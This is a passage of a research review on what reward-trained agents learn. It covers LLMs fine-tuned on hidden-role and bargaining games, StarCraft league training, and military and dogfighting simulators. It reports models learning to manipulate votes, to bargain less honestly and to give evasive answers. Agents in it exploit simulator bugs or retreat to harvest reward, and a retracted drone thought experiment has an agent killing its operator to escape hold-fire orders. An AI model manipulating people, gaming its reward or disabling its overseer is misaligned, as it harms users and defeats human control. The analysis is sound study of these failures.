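In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on six hidden-role games with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and found no reliable improvement. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but finished at about 0.38. He and colleagues' model may have done better because it had already learned by imitating winners.

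One role, the Assassin in the game Avalon, did improve steadily in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The Assassin belongs to the evil side and can win at the end by identifying a good player called Merlin. Rewarded for winning, it learned to say little rather than lie elaborately, often giving short replies of agreement throughout the game and saving its effort for the final guess.

Zhang and colleagues got clearer results when they rewarded manipulation directly. In a shorter form of Werewolf, they trained the Minion, a player who helps the werewolf. Its reward rose when the other players voted for the innocent player it had chosen and spared the werewolf. The share of votes that spared the werewolf increased by 36.5% for DeepSeek-7B, but by only 3.3% for Qwen3-4B. Because the reward specified the manipulation, this is evidence that models can learn to manipulate, but not that training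 them to win makes them do so. The researchers also measured votes and wins rather than lies. The evidence from *One Model, All Roles* (2026) is a win rate too. Training a model to play every role in Werewolf raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%.

### Training on bargaining and shared dilemmas

Unlike a werewolf, a buyer or seller can gain without deceiving anyone, because an honest deal can benefit both sides. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes bargaining agents rewarded for their own profit. Training either the buyer or the seller made that agent bargain harder and less honestly, even with a penalty for straying from the original model, much like the one in human-regularised training. When both were trained together, they lost some of the value they could have shared.

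This is the most direct evidence that rewarding a language model for its own success can make it less truthful. But it involves two strangers trading, and an agent with a long alliance to protect might learn differently.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether training for reward also erodes cooperation in language models. The small networks in Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma started from random behaviour and learned to defect, but language models start with cooperative habits learned from people, which might have kept them from doing the same. The researchers removed the game's name and called its two actions A and B to keep the models from recognising the game.

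Training for reward caused several open models to lose the cooperation they began with. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing goods, they drifted to greedy play when each learned to maximise its own reward, even in the dividing game that let players send each other messages. The trained agents could also exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which Piche and colleagues found to be cooperative to its own detriment. By the definition used here, however, an agent that defects from the first round does not betray anyone.

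A different learning rule prevented this. Training normally strengthens an action according to its *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out for the agent than usual. Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces the agent's advantage in round $t$, written $A_t^1$, with

$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1\Big)A_t^2.$$

Here $A_t^2$ is the other player's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts rounds that are further away, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The sum in brackets is positive if recent rounds have gone well for the agent and negative if they have gone badly.

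In an invented example, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If recent rounds went well and the coefficient on $A_t^2$ is 0.5, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and training strengthens cooperation. If they went badly and the coefficient is −0.5, the total is −1 − 0.5 × 3 = −2.5, and training weakens it. The agent learns to help players who have treated it well and to stop helping those who have not.

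Agents trained this way cooperated with each other, punished greedy players and withstood an opponent that was learning to exploit them. As with LOLA, the change in behavior came from the learning rule, since each agent still pursued only its own reward.

### Do habits learned in games carry over to other tasks?

He and colleagues also tested their model on AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. Another model played the user. Judges then classified the assistant's behavior in 290 conversations as truthful, lying outright or lying partially, which meant concealing the problem or being evasive.

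| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winners | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates from reward | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates from reward | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Training on wins made outright lies less common outside the games, but evasive answers replaced them. The model ended up more truthful than it started because it had imitated other models' winning turns, not because of reward. The changes in truthfulness after that imitation were too small to distinguish from chance.

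He and colleagues see the same preference here as in the games, where the model moved from checkable falsehoods to vague suspicion. The resemblance is suggestive, but the model had learned both to hide and to find hidden players, so either role could be responsible. The versions trained on reward also failed to act on about 4% of their turns, and an assistant that does not answer may look evasive. Training one copy only as a villager and another only as a werewolf, then testing both, would help separate these explanations.

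The results for skill are mixed too. He and colleagues rated their models in 17 competitive games, most of them unlike the ones used in training. The models became stronger in games with hidden roles, and two of the three model sizes also improved at bargaining. They did not change significantly in bluffing games, broader games of social strategy or simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wenyue Hua and others, who trained small models in six kinds of two-party negotiation and coordination. Training on one kind helped most with others that had a similar structure.

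## Do StarCraft agents learn to attack first?

One-against-one StarCraft II has no allies to betray, but it can show whether agents learn to attack early. In at least two projects, agents trained to win learned to attack very early. DeepMind's AlphaStar agents dropped these attacks as other agents learned to beat them. The Chinese company Tencent ran a smaller copy of AlphaStar's training, and its agents got stuck using early attacks. Neither team published when its agents first attacked, so most of the evidence is about which units they built and which opponents they beat.

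### Rushing or growing

A StarCraft player starts with a small base and a few workers, and whatever the player spends on soldiers can't go toward more workers. A rush puts nearly everything into soldiers at once. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a worker and a soldier each cost 50 minerals and that a worker gathers 50 minerals a minute. One player buys ten soldiers and the other buys ten workers. After a minute, the workers have gathered enough to buy ten soldiers, and after two minutes, enough to buy twenty. The rusher has the bigger army for only about a minute and has to do serious damage in that time.

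A player who expects the rush can stop it with a few early soldiers or defensive towers, especially since the defender's reinforcements don't have to cross the map. But these defences slow the player's growth, which puts the player behind an opponent who risked building none. When DeepMind announced its *AlphaStar* system in 2019, it compared StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. The table illustrates this with invented chances of winning for the player on the left.

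| | Against a rush | Against greedy growth | Against safe growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Greedy growth (no early defences) | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Safe growth (some early defences) | 70% | 40% | 50% |

Rushing beats greedy growth, greedy growth beats safe growth, and safe growth beats rushing, so how often an agent should rush depends on its opponents. If none of them rush, rushing is the best choice when more than half of them grow greedily. Against opponents who can exploit any pattern, an agent does best to rush in one game out of six, grow greedily in two and grow safely in three. Some rushing is part of good play because opponents of an agent that never rushed could do without early defences.

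All of these strategies involve attacking, because a player wins by destroying the opponent's buildings. The greedy player attacks later, with a larger army. Unlike the agents in Leibo and colleagues' apple game, two StarCraft players can't both gain by leaving each other alone. A truce could only end in a draw, which is worth no more to equal players than the average result of fighting.

Counting first strikes doesn't help much when an agent plays against a copy of itself, because each side will strike first about equally often, however patient the agent is. It is more useful to measure how early the agent attacks and how much economic growth it gives up to do so.

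### AlphaStar's early rushes

DeepMind trained the first version of AlphaStar on a single map, with both sides playing Protoss, one of the game's three races. A network first learned to imitate human games, until it could beat the built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. Agents that started from this network then played each other in a league for 14 days. DeepMind kept adding new competitors and frozen copies of old ones to the league.

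Early in the league, the agents favoured what players call "cheesy" strategies, risky tricks that work on an unprepared opponent. They rushed with Photon Cannons, defensive towers that a player can also build next to an enemy base, and with Dark Templars, soldiers that stay invisible unless the opponent can detect them. Later agents abandoned these rushes. Some built more workers than a base normally has, and some sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers.

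That last tactic is still an attack, so the agents gave up risky attempts at a very quick win without necessarily becoming peaceful in the early game. DeepMind's explanation is that new strategies appeared that could defeat the old ones, and it notes that human players had gone through a similar process since the game's release. This fits the invented table, where rushing stops being worthwhile once enough opponents prepare for it. But the announcement gives no figures for how many agents rushed or when they stopped. Some agents also had goals besides winning that shaped their play, such as building more of a particular unit.

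### How the full league worked

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that played all three races. Its basic reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for delay, so a win after four minutes was worth as much as one after forty. Rushing could therefore earn more reward only by winning more often. Discounting could have encouraged rushes by making quick wins worth more than slow ones, although it made Leibo and colleagues' agents less aggressive.

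The league trained three kinds of agent for 44 days and saved almost 900 players along the way.

- *Main agents*, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and most of the others against past players from the whole league.
- *Main exploiters* trained to beat the main agents. Once they won more than 70% of games against all three, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy and reset them to the network that imitates people.
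- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The system reset them only a quarter of the time after saving a copy.

When a main agent played past players, it mostly met the ones that gave it trouble. If it won a share $x$ of its games against some opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent again was proportional to

$$(1-x)^p,$$

where $p$ is a positive number. With $p = 2$, for example, an opponent that the agent beats 30% of the time comes up 49 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. A successful rush would keep coming back until the main agent learned to stop it.

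An exploiter may rush because one particular opponent is vulnerable to rushes, so its behavior is weak evidence about what works in general. Vinyals and colleagues searched the whole league for rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter and around 200 among main agents alone. The main agents therefore mostly improved instead of cycling between strategies. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server.

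### How much of AlphaStar's play came from people

AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate 971,000 human games. During reinforcement learning, they received a penalty for straying from the network trained on those games, much as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy. The main agents also sometimes earned extra reward for making the same buildings and units as in a randomly chosen human game. An opening rush by AlphaStar could therefore be copied from human play.

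Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data contributed by leaving parts of it out. They did this in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. The Elo ratings below are scaled so that a program that never acts gets 0.

| How the agent learned | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
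| The same, with a penalty for straying from that network | 1,400 |
| The same, with guidance from human build orders and unit choices | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the game's weakest built-in opponent, which scored 418. The built-in Elite opponent scored 603. Within this amount of training, the agent had not learned from reward alone to win by rushing or in any other way.

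Vinyals and colleagues explain that a new strategy often requires a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps and does badly until an agent has learned all of it. An agent that fights well with ground troops will lose more games when it first tries aircraft. Similarly, an agent that wins by rushing would probably lose more at first if it built a large economy before it knew how to use one. It could get stuck on rushing even if building an economy would eventually win it more games.

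The experiment measured how well the agents played, not when they attacked, so it can't show whether human data made AlphaStar more or less aggressive. It does show that AlphaStar is a poor test of what agents learn from reward alone.

### A smaller league that got stuck on early attacks

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt at Tencent to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. The system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at about 1/30. It played only Zerg against Zerg, on one map. The agents again started by imitating human play, and their reward and their penalty for departing from it followed AlphaStar's.

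In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, either a rush with Zerglings, which are cheap, fast soldiers, or a push with sturdier units called Roaches. The rest of the league also used few kinds of unit. Han and colleagues suspected that the agents had explored too little. Longer training alone did not seem to be enough, since an early version of their paper mentions a run of more than 20 days, with an older network, in which agents used a similarly narrow range of units.

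They made three changes:

- They trained six extra imitation networks, each on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. Exploiters could also continue from an earlier version that was slightly weaker than the main agent, instead of always starting again.
- They wrote six rules for situations in which the right response is well known. For example, after seeing enemy aircraft, the main agent learned to construct a building needed for units that can shoot them down.
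- They penalised agents for straying from their own version of about 12 hours earlier. This kept learning stable without tying the agents as closely to an imitation network that was fairly weak.

The exploiters then used a much wider range of units, and the main agent adapted. When an opponent used flying Mutalisks, it built many Hydralisks, which can shoot flying units. When an opponent rushed with Zerglings and exploding units called Banelings, it built the same units. After up to 57 days of training, it won all 24 games against two players of Master rank, who specialised in other races, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

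These changes did not alter the rules of the game or the main agent's reward for winning, so the early attacks in the first attempts were not an inevitable result of rewarding wins. But the designers supplied much of the variety themselves, and they did not report how often the final agent still attacked early. When it played against itself, it tended to build Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers (which develop from Roaches). A Zerg player can produce all of these without upgrading the first main building.

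### AlphaStar's Zerg and its trouble with other people's rushes

AlphaStar's Zerg agent may have had a similar habit. One close follower of the game complained in 2019 that it predictably attacked early, and that these attacks were easy to defend against if expected. The viewer argued that this also weakened AlphaStar's other two agents, because they never practised against a Zerg player aiming for a long game.

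The recorded games give some support to the complaint. Han and colleagues found that against human Zerg players, AlphaStar's Zerg agent built only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens, all of which are available early. But these units can also defend a base, and unit counts don't show when an agent attacked.

Early units may just be good in games between two Zerg players. Strong human players use them too. *TacticCraft* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example build order from this match-up in which the building needed for Roaches goes up after 2 minutes and 27 seconds. Han and colleagues suggest that the best play between two Zerg players may not require much variety.

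AlphaStar was also vulnerable to rushes by others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmasters easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, a trick that agents in its first league had used and dropped. Han and colleagues' early version describes another game, in which a human player hid a worker. AlphaStar ignored it and lost to a rush with workers and defensive structures.

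These losses are surprising because AlphaStar's main agents had improved during training against a set of 17 test strategies that included a cannon rush. Huang and colleagues blame poor scouting. AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing, so it often could not respond in time. They also trained their own copy of AlphaStar and found that its exploiters became worse at finding weaknesses as the main agent grew stronger. If the exploiters no longer attack in unusual ways, the main agent gets little practice defending against such attacks.

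Their own system, ROA-Star, tells most of its exploiters which strategy to follow, including human strategies that the main agent has rarely managed to carry out. It also has a network that predicts the opponent's strategy, and it rewards agents for scouting that makes the prediction more accurate. After ten days of training, ROA-Star won 44% of its games against its hardest opponent from the two leagues, while the copy of AlphaStar won 1% against its own. The fully trained ROA-Star later won 32 of 60 games against three professional players, who had time between games to study its weaknesses.

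Scouting can make an agent more selective about when it attacks. In the invented table, a player who knew the opponent's plan in advance would rush only against greedy growth, prepare defences against a rush, and grow greedily against safe growth. Huang and colleagues did not report whether ROA-Star attacked less often or later than AlphaStar.

### Good strategy, easy exploration or weak opponents?

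Photon Cannon and Dark Templar rushes died out in AlphaStar's first league, which suggests that the agents had learned to exploit weak opponents. If rushing were a good strategy in general, it should have survived against opponents who knew how to defend. A researcher could test this by training a later agent further against only the early, careless opponents. If it went back to rushing, and stopped again when the stronger opponents returned, the opponents would be the cause of the rushing.

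The Tencent experiments are better evidence that agents can also get stuck. Han and colleagues ran their copy of AlphaStar's league and their improved league for a week each, with the same total computing power. The improved league produced stronger main agents, so better play was possible than the copied league had found. But the improved agents may have won by carrying out the same early attacks more skilfully. Recording when each side attacked in those games would help settle this.

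In self-play, it is hard to tell whether an agent rushes because its opponents are weak or because it explores poorly. The opponents are learning too, and a rush keeps working if none of them discovers the defence. Researchers could test the agent against a strong, human-like opponent that already defends well. An agent that was only exploiting weak opponents should change its strategy fairly quickly. If it keeps rushing and losing, it probably can't find an alternative by trial and error, and a few demonstrations of economic play should help it more than further practice.

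In Generals.io, a simpler strategy game, players expand across a grid and try to find the enemy's base. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) reports that an agent learned through self-play to expand efficiently at the start, defend itself and time its attacks well. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded only at the end of the game and played only its current self, without a league. So agents trained to win through self-play don't always end up with a crude rush. Exploration is probably easier in Generals.io, which has far fewer kinds of action than StarCraft.

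Fear of being attacked is a less likely explanation for StarCraft rushes, at least when defenders have an advantage. In the invented table, a player who expects a rush wins 70% of the time by preparing defences and only 50% by rushing too. Rushing out of fear makes sense only if it works better than defending, which may be true in some match-ups. Nobody seems to have tested whether these agents rushed more often when they expected their opponent to rush.

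### Attack times in newer work

No StarCraft study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how the timing of attacks changes as agents learn from reward. Ma, Jiang and colleagues' *TacticCraft* comes fairly close. It adds small networks to an existing agent so that a user can choose a more aggressive or more economic style. One version set to favor its economy built an unusual number of defensive structures, which worked well against rushes. But these networks learned from human games rather than from winning, and the paper reports no attack times.

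*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports attack times for a system with no special training on StarCraft. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sets the long-term plan and a faster model picks each action. In its four wins against the game's built-in opponent, the system ordered a second base between 2:39 and 2:57 and first attacked between 7:22 and 8:11. In a fifth game, against a stronger opponent that could see more of the map, it never ordered an attack and lost after about ten minutes.

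This system grew first and attacked later, but reward from StarCraft games can't be the reason. GPT-6 may have learned from human writing that early growth tends to help, and the designers' code included separate thresholds for starting and stopping an attack. Aggression can also be a setting, as it is in *TacticCraft*, where users choose it. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes several styles for StarCraft's built-in opponent, including one that rushes and one that puts long-term growth first.

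A better test could use recordings DeepMind has already published of AlphaStar's online games against people at three stages: after imitation only, after 27 days in the league and after 44 days. Researchers could measure when each version first attacked and how many workers it had at the time. AlphaStar met stronger opponents as its rating rose, so they would also need to compare it with human players of the same rating. If the league-trained versions attacked earlier than both the imitation-only version and those players, this would be good evidence that league training, rather than imitation, had made AlphaStar more aggressive.

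## What do agents trained in military simulators learn to do?

AlphaStar's basic reward depended only on who won. Designers of military simulators usually also reward particular acts, such as taking ground or destroying a unit, so an agent may attack only because attacks were rewarded. Behaviour that the designers did not ask for is more informative. In these simulators it includes sacrificing units, exploiting software errors, flying straight at an enemy plane and, in one case, avoiding combat altogether.

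### Commanding a brigade

Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, describe "artificial commanders" that they trained at the US Army Research Laboratory. In their scenario, TigerClaw, a blue force must cross a wadi (a desert riverbed), defeat a red force and take control of certain places. Units can cross the wadi at only a few points.

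The researchers first built TigerClaw inside StarCraft II, changing the game's units to resemble tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft. They also replaced the game's scoring. The agent gained 10 points when its force crossed the wadi and lost 10 for going back. It gained 10 for each red unit destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own blue units destroyed. Blue units fired only on the agent's orders. The red force either followed a script or was controlled by a built-in StarCraft opponent set to attack with all its units.

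After 8,000 simulated battles against the built-in opponent, the agent scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units. The comparison is rough, since the human played only ten battles.

The second version used OpSim, a simulator that the military uses for planning. The agent gained 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and 0.5 for damaging one, and lost the same amounts when its own units were destroyed or damaged. At every step it also lost 0.01 points for each kilometre between it and its destination. The researchers compared the agent with a commander that followed rules written by military experts. The agent lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, compared with about 4 for the rule-based commander, and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, compared with 5.4. It fought only with its tanks and fighting infantry and kept its vulnerable units away from the fighting.

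The agent was rewarded for destroying enemy units, so the higher enemy losses are unsurprising. They don't show that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination would have destroyed as many. The penalty for distance also discouraged waiting. With these weights, waiting for ten steps at a distance of 10 km loses the agent 1 point, the same as losing a unit.

Goecks and colleagues warn that their agents will sacrifice units if this leads to a higher reward at the end. Under the StarCraft scoring, for example, an agent gains a net 10 points by sending one unit to certain destruction so that the others can destroy two enemies. A human commander might refuse to give that order. The researchers already penalised losses, but they found it hard to balance this penalty against the other goals. They don't report how often the agents sacrificed units, but in both versions the agents lost fewer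 units overall than the human player or the rule-based commander.

Goecks and colleagues also warn about loopholes. In early experiments, an agent discovered that an error in the simulator let tanks cross terrain that should have been impassable. They note that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone examines the trained agent's behavior. This matters for judging aggression because a surprise attack across that terrain would look like a daring first strike in the record of a battle, when the agent had only learned that tanks could cross it.

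### Fighting on a hexagonal board

The reward in Atlatl, the Naval Postgraduate School's simulator, affected the value of an attack more subtly. In *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, Black and Darken (2024) trained agents on randomly generated boards from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12 hexagons. Each board had one city, placed nearer the weaker side, or in the middle if the sides were equal. A 5 × 5 game had three to five units per side and lasted 20 phases (ten turns for each side).

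In Atlatl, a side earns 24 points per phase for controlling the city and up to 100 for destroying a unit, so holding the city for five phases is worth more than destroying an enemy unit. Some attacks may be a means of controlling the city, because driving an enemy away from it can earn more points than the damage does.

The opponent was a script called Pass-Agg, short for "passive" and "aggressive". It compares the strength of the two sides to decide whether to attack or defend. Either way, its units attack any enemy in a neighbouring hexagon. A unit with no enemy next to it moves towards a city or an enemy if the script rates that as useful, and otherwise stays put.

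Black and Darken trained two kinds of agent for 10 million steps per board size. One received the whole board as input. The other received a detailed view of the area around the unit it was moving and a compressed summary of everything further away. The table gives average scores over 100,000 games against Pass-Agg.

| Player | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 12 × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, local view | 181 | 225 | 88 | −395 | −909 |
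| Learned, whole board | 32 | −489 | −654 | −886 | −1,307 |
| Pass-Agg | 50 | 124 | 125 | 131 | 129 |
| Random moves | −340 | −629 | −724 | −948 | −1,365 |

The agent with the local view scored higher than the script on boards up to 5 × 5 but lower on boards of 6 × 6 or larger. On large boards, the agent that saw everything played barely better than random.

Learning agents did much better when they faced the same starting position every time. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024), Black and Darken trained agents on a single 10 × 10 scenario with two to four units per side. The agents averaged 1,096 points with the whole board as input and 1,071 with the local view, while the script averaged 814. An agent can learn to fight one battle well without learning how to fight in general, and this may also be true of the commanders trained on TigerClaw. In their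 2025 paper, Black and Darken conclude that reinforcement learning has yet to surpass people or hand-written agents in combat simulations for wargaming.

### How the reward treated losses

The Atlatl agents did not train directly on the game's score. At each step, they received

$$R = \max(R_{\text{raw}},\,0)\cdot\frac{S_c}{S_o} + B_t I_t.$$

Here $R_{\text{raw}}$ is the change in the score since the previous step, $S_c$ is the current strength of the agent's force and $S_o$ is its strength at the start. The bonus $B_t$ is 25 points, and $I_t$ is 1 when the game ends and 0 before that.

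Multiplying the points gained by the remaining strength is meant to make the agent preserve its units. If it gains 40 points with 70% of its force left, it receives 28, less than the 30 it would get for gaining 30 points with no losses. But gaining 50 points with 70% left earns it 35, so the agent should accept losses whenever the gain is large enough.

The reward is also never negative, so an agent can be rewarded for an attack that ends up lowering its score. Suppose an agent with three fresh units attacks and gains 30 points, then loses 45 points in a later step when the enemy replies. The score has fallen by 15, but the agent has received a reward of 30 for the attack and nothing for the reply. The only penalty is that it now has 85% of its strength, so it will receive 15% less for any later gains. The attack still increases its total reward unless those gains would have been worth more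 than 200 points at full strength.

Black and Darken also discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.93 per step, so points ten steps away count for slightly less than half. If each unit's move is a step, ten steps may be a single turn on a large board. The discount makes the later harm from a weakened force count for even less. The agents therefore had a stronger incentive to attack than the game's own score would have given them. The experiments don't show how much difference this made, because the researchers reported the agents' scores but not their attacks, and did not compare this reward with the plain score.

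The same feature may have contributed to the heavy defeats on large boards. An agent that can no longer gain points receives a reward of zero whether it loses another 10 points or another 500, so it has no incentive to limit its losses.

Losses matter least on the last turn, when there are no later gains to reduce. An agent can then move next to an enemy without penalty, even if a real unit would be destroyed a moment later. The formula, as printed, adds the 25-point bonus whatever the units do, so the bonus shouldn't change which final move is best. Black and Darken write that it discourages units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn, but they don't explain why. Multiplying the bonus by the fraction of the force that remains would give a clearer incentive. An agent that lost 30% of its force on the last turn would then get 17.5 points instead of 25.

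This resembles how Kramár and colleagues' Learned Deviator betrays other players late in Diplomacy games. In both cases, little time is left for the consequences to hurt the agent.

### Why a dogfighting agent flew straight at its opponents

In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16 fighter jets. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account. Falco, an agent from the small company Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent in the final by 16 kills to 4, then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The organisers attribute much of Falco's success to aggressive, accurate gun attacks from the front. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Falco turned towards its opponent at once, fired while flying directly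 at it and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

Falco's reward, the rules of the simulation and the lack of real danger all seem to have contributed to these attacks.

Brett Darcey, a vice president of Heron, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Falco's reward was based mainly on the distance to the target and how directly the plane's nose pointed at it. "We never told it to shoot on the merge like that", Darcey said, referring to the moment when two planes meet. Falco trained in a league similar to AlphaStar's. According to Darcey, the agents became so good at conventional manoeuvres, in which each plane tries to get behind the other, that many fights ended in draws. Agents that fired head-on then began to win more often, and Heron kept the winners.

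Lockheed's agent is a useful comparison because it included several policies with different rewards. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) rewarded one policy for pointing at the opponent from directly behind it. For two "shooter" policies, they replaced this term with one that depended only on where the plane's nose was pointing. The shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, which Pope and colleagues attribute to the reward no longer favoring attacks from behind. The policies also trained from different starting positions, so the reward may not fully explain the difference. Even so, the result suggests that a reward like Heron's leaves the agent free to attack from the front, and that a slightly different reward would have discouraged it.

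The rules made such attacks worthwhile. Instead of firing bullets, an agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its own plane's nose. Damage per second was four times as high at 1,000 feet as at 2,500, and the angle of the attack did not affect it. A plane lost if its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight still undecided after five minutes was a draw.

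The simulation left out some restrictions from pilot training. Pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from too far in front of the other plane, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. Falco and Banger both broke these limits routinely. The limits would not apply in real combat, so ignoring them is not necessarily unrealistic. But Banger said that following them for years builds habits, and that he might be uncomfortable taking a shot that risked a collision. The missing restrictions therefore help explain both why Falco could attack this way and why it did so well against a person.

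Falco also depended on aiming well. When two agents flew at each other, both could do damage, and Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that Falco won many of these exchanges because it kept its opponent in the cone for longer. Falco had perfect information about both planes' positions, which a real aircraft would not have. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, as saying the AI might even have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact", though nobody seems to have identified one.

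The Center for Public Integrity suggests that an AI system has no instinct for self-preservation. Falco did have a reason to survive, because it lost the fight if its plane was destroyed, but it faced no further penalty. A larger penalty would change how good its 16–4 result against Lockheed looks. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, Falco averaged 0.6 per fight, far better than a draw. If losing a plane and its pilot counts as −10, the average falls to −1.2, worse than a draw. The average equals a draw when a loss is four times as bad as a win is good. This is only an illustration, because not all 20 fights were decided head-on, but an air force might well refuse to accept losing a plane in every fifth fight.

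Agents did learn to avoid a danger that the designers had penalized. Heron's earlier agents flew below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. The company then made eliminating these crashes its main goal, and when Banger took the fifth fight to low altitude, Falco didn't crash. A similar penalty for near-collisions might have made head-on attacks rarer. Researchers could also add a penalty for destroying a plane at close range, because a real pilot who does this risks flying into the debris. If an agent retrained with these penalties still attacked from the front, accurate aiming alone would be enough to explain the tactic.

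The agents' style also depended on whom they fought. Falco manoeuvred conventionally when an opponent avoided the head-on pass. Pope and colleagues compared an aggressive shooter, which sought the most damaging shots at close range, with a more conservative one. In sets of 100 fights against aggressive opponents, the conservative shooter won an average of 28 and the aggressive shooter won 19. Both averaged 22 wins against defensive opponents.

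DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes the contest as a "limited environment". The agency has since begun to move AI pilots from simulation into real F-16s and plans to extend the flight tests to several aircraft at once. Consequences that a simulator left out will matter more in real flight.

### The simulated drone that killed its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a more alarming story at a conference in London, about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying its targets. Sometimes its human operator told it not to attack. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". Hamilton said that after its trainers began deducting points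 for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to contact it.

No such simulation took place. Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces the society's update, in which he says, "We've never run that experiment". He adds that the Air Force has not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. The Air Force also denied that the test had happened, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*.

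The story is therefore not evidence of what trained agents do. Hamilton still considers the outcome plausible, and the reasoning behind it is sound, though limited. Attacking the operator would be instrumental, like tagging a rival in Leibo and colleagues' apple game, which agents did learn to do.

Whether an agent would learn this depends on details the story leaves out. The simulator would have to include an operator whom the drone could hit, and the operator's death would have to stop the orders to hold fire. The drone would also have to earn points for a target it had been told not to attack, because otherwise it would gain nothing by stopping the orders. It would have to hit the operator or the tower at least occasionally during training, or it would never discover that this helped. A researcher could build such a simulation quite easily and vary these conditions one at a time.

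### Agents that learned to hold back

Agents in real experiments have also shown the opposite problem, avoiding fights because doing so earns more reward. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes a squad of computer-controlled fighters training against scripted opponents. In each game, the squad received one of four strategies, such as surrounding the enemy or retreating, and earned small rewards for following it. One opponent, the Evasive Bot, keeps moving away and attacks only at close range. Training collapsed after about 1.6 million steps, with the squad and the bot both retreating and the squad collecting its small rewards without any combat.

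The researchers removed the problem without changing the reward by no longer assigning the retreat strategy against the Evasive Bot and another opponent that sometimes retreats. The squad had found an easy source of reward rather than becoming generally peaceful, much as Goecks and colleagues' agent had found a way for tanks to cross impassable ground.

Agents can also show restraint when aggression would not lower their reward. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) examines agents built by two teams to defend a simulated computer network. Both agents got the best possible reward, zero, against an attacker that did nothing. Any action except restoring a computer would have earned the same reward, yet both did nothing at nearly every step. Once an active attacker broke into an important part of the network, they immediately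 restored the affected computer, which was often an excessive response to a minor intrusion. It is unclear how much of the restraint came from learning and how much from the teams' own code. The defenders could not strike back at the attacker, so the result is about overreaction rather than first strikes.

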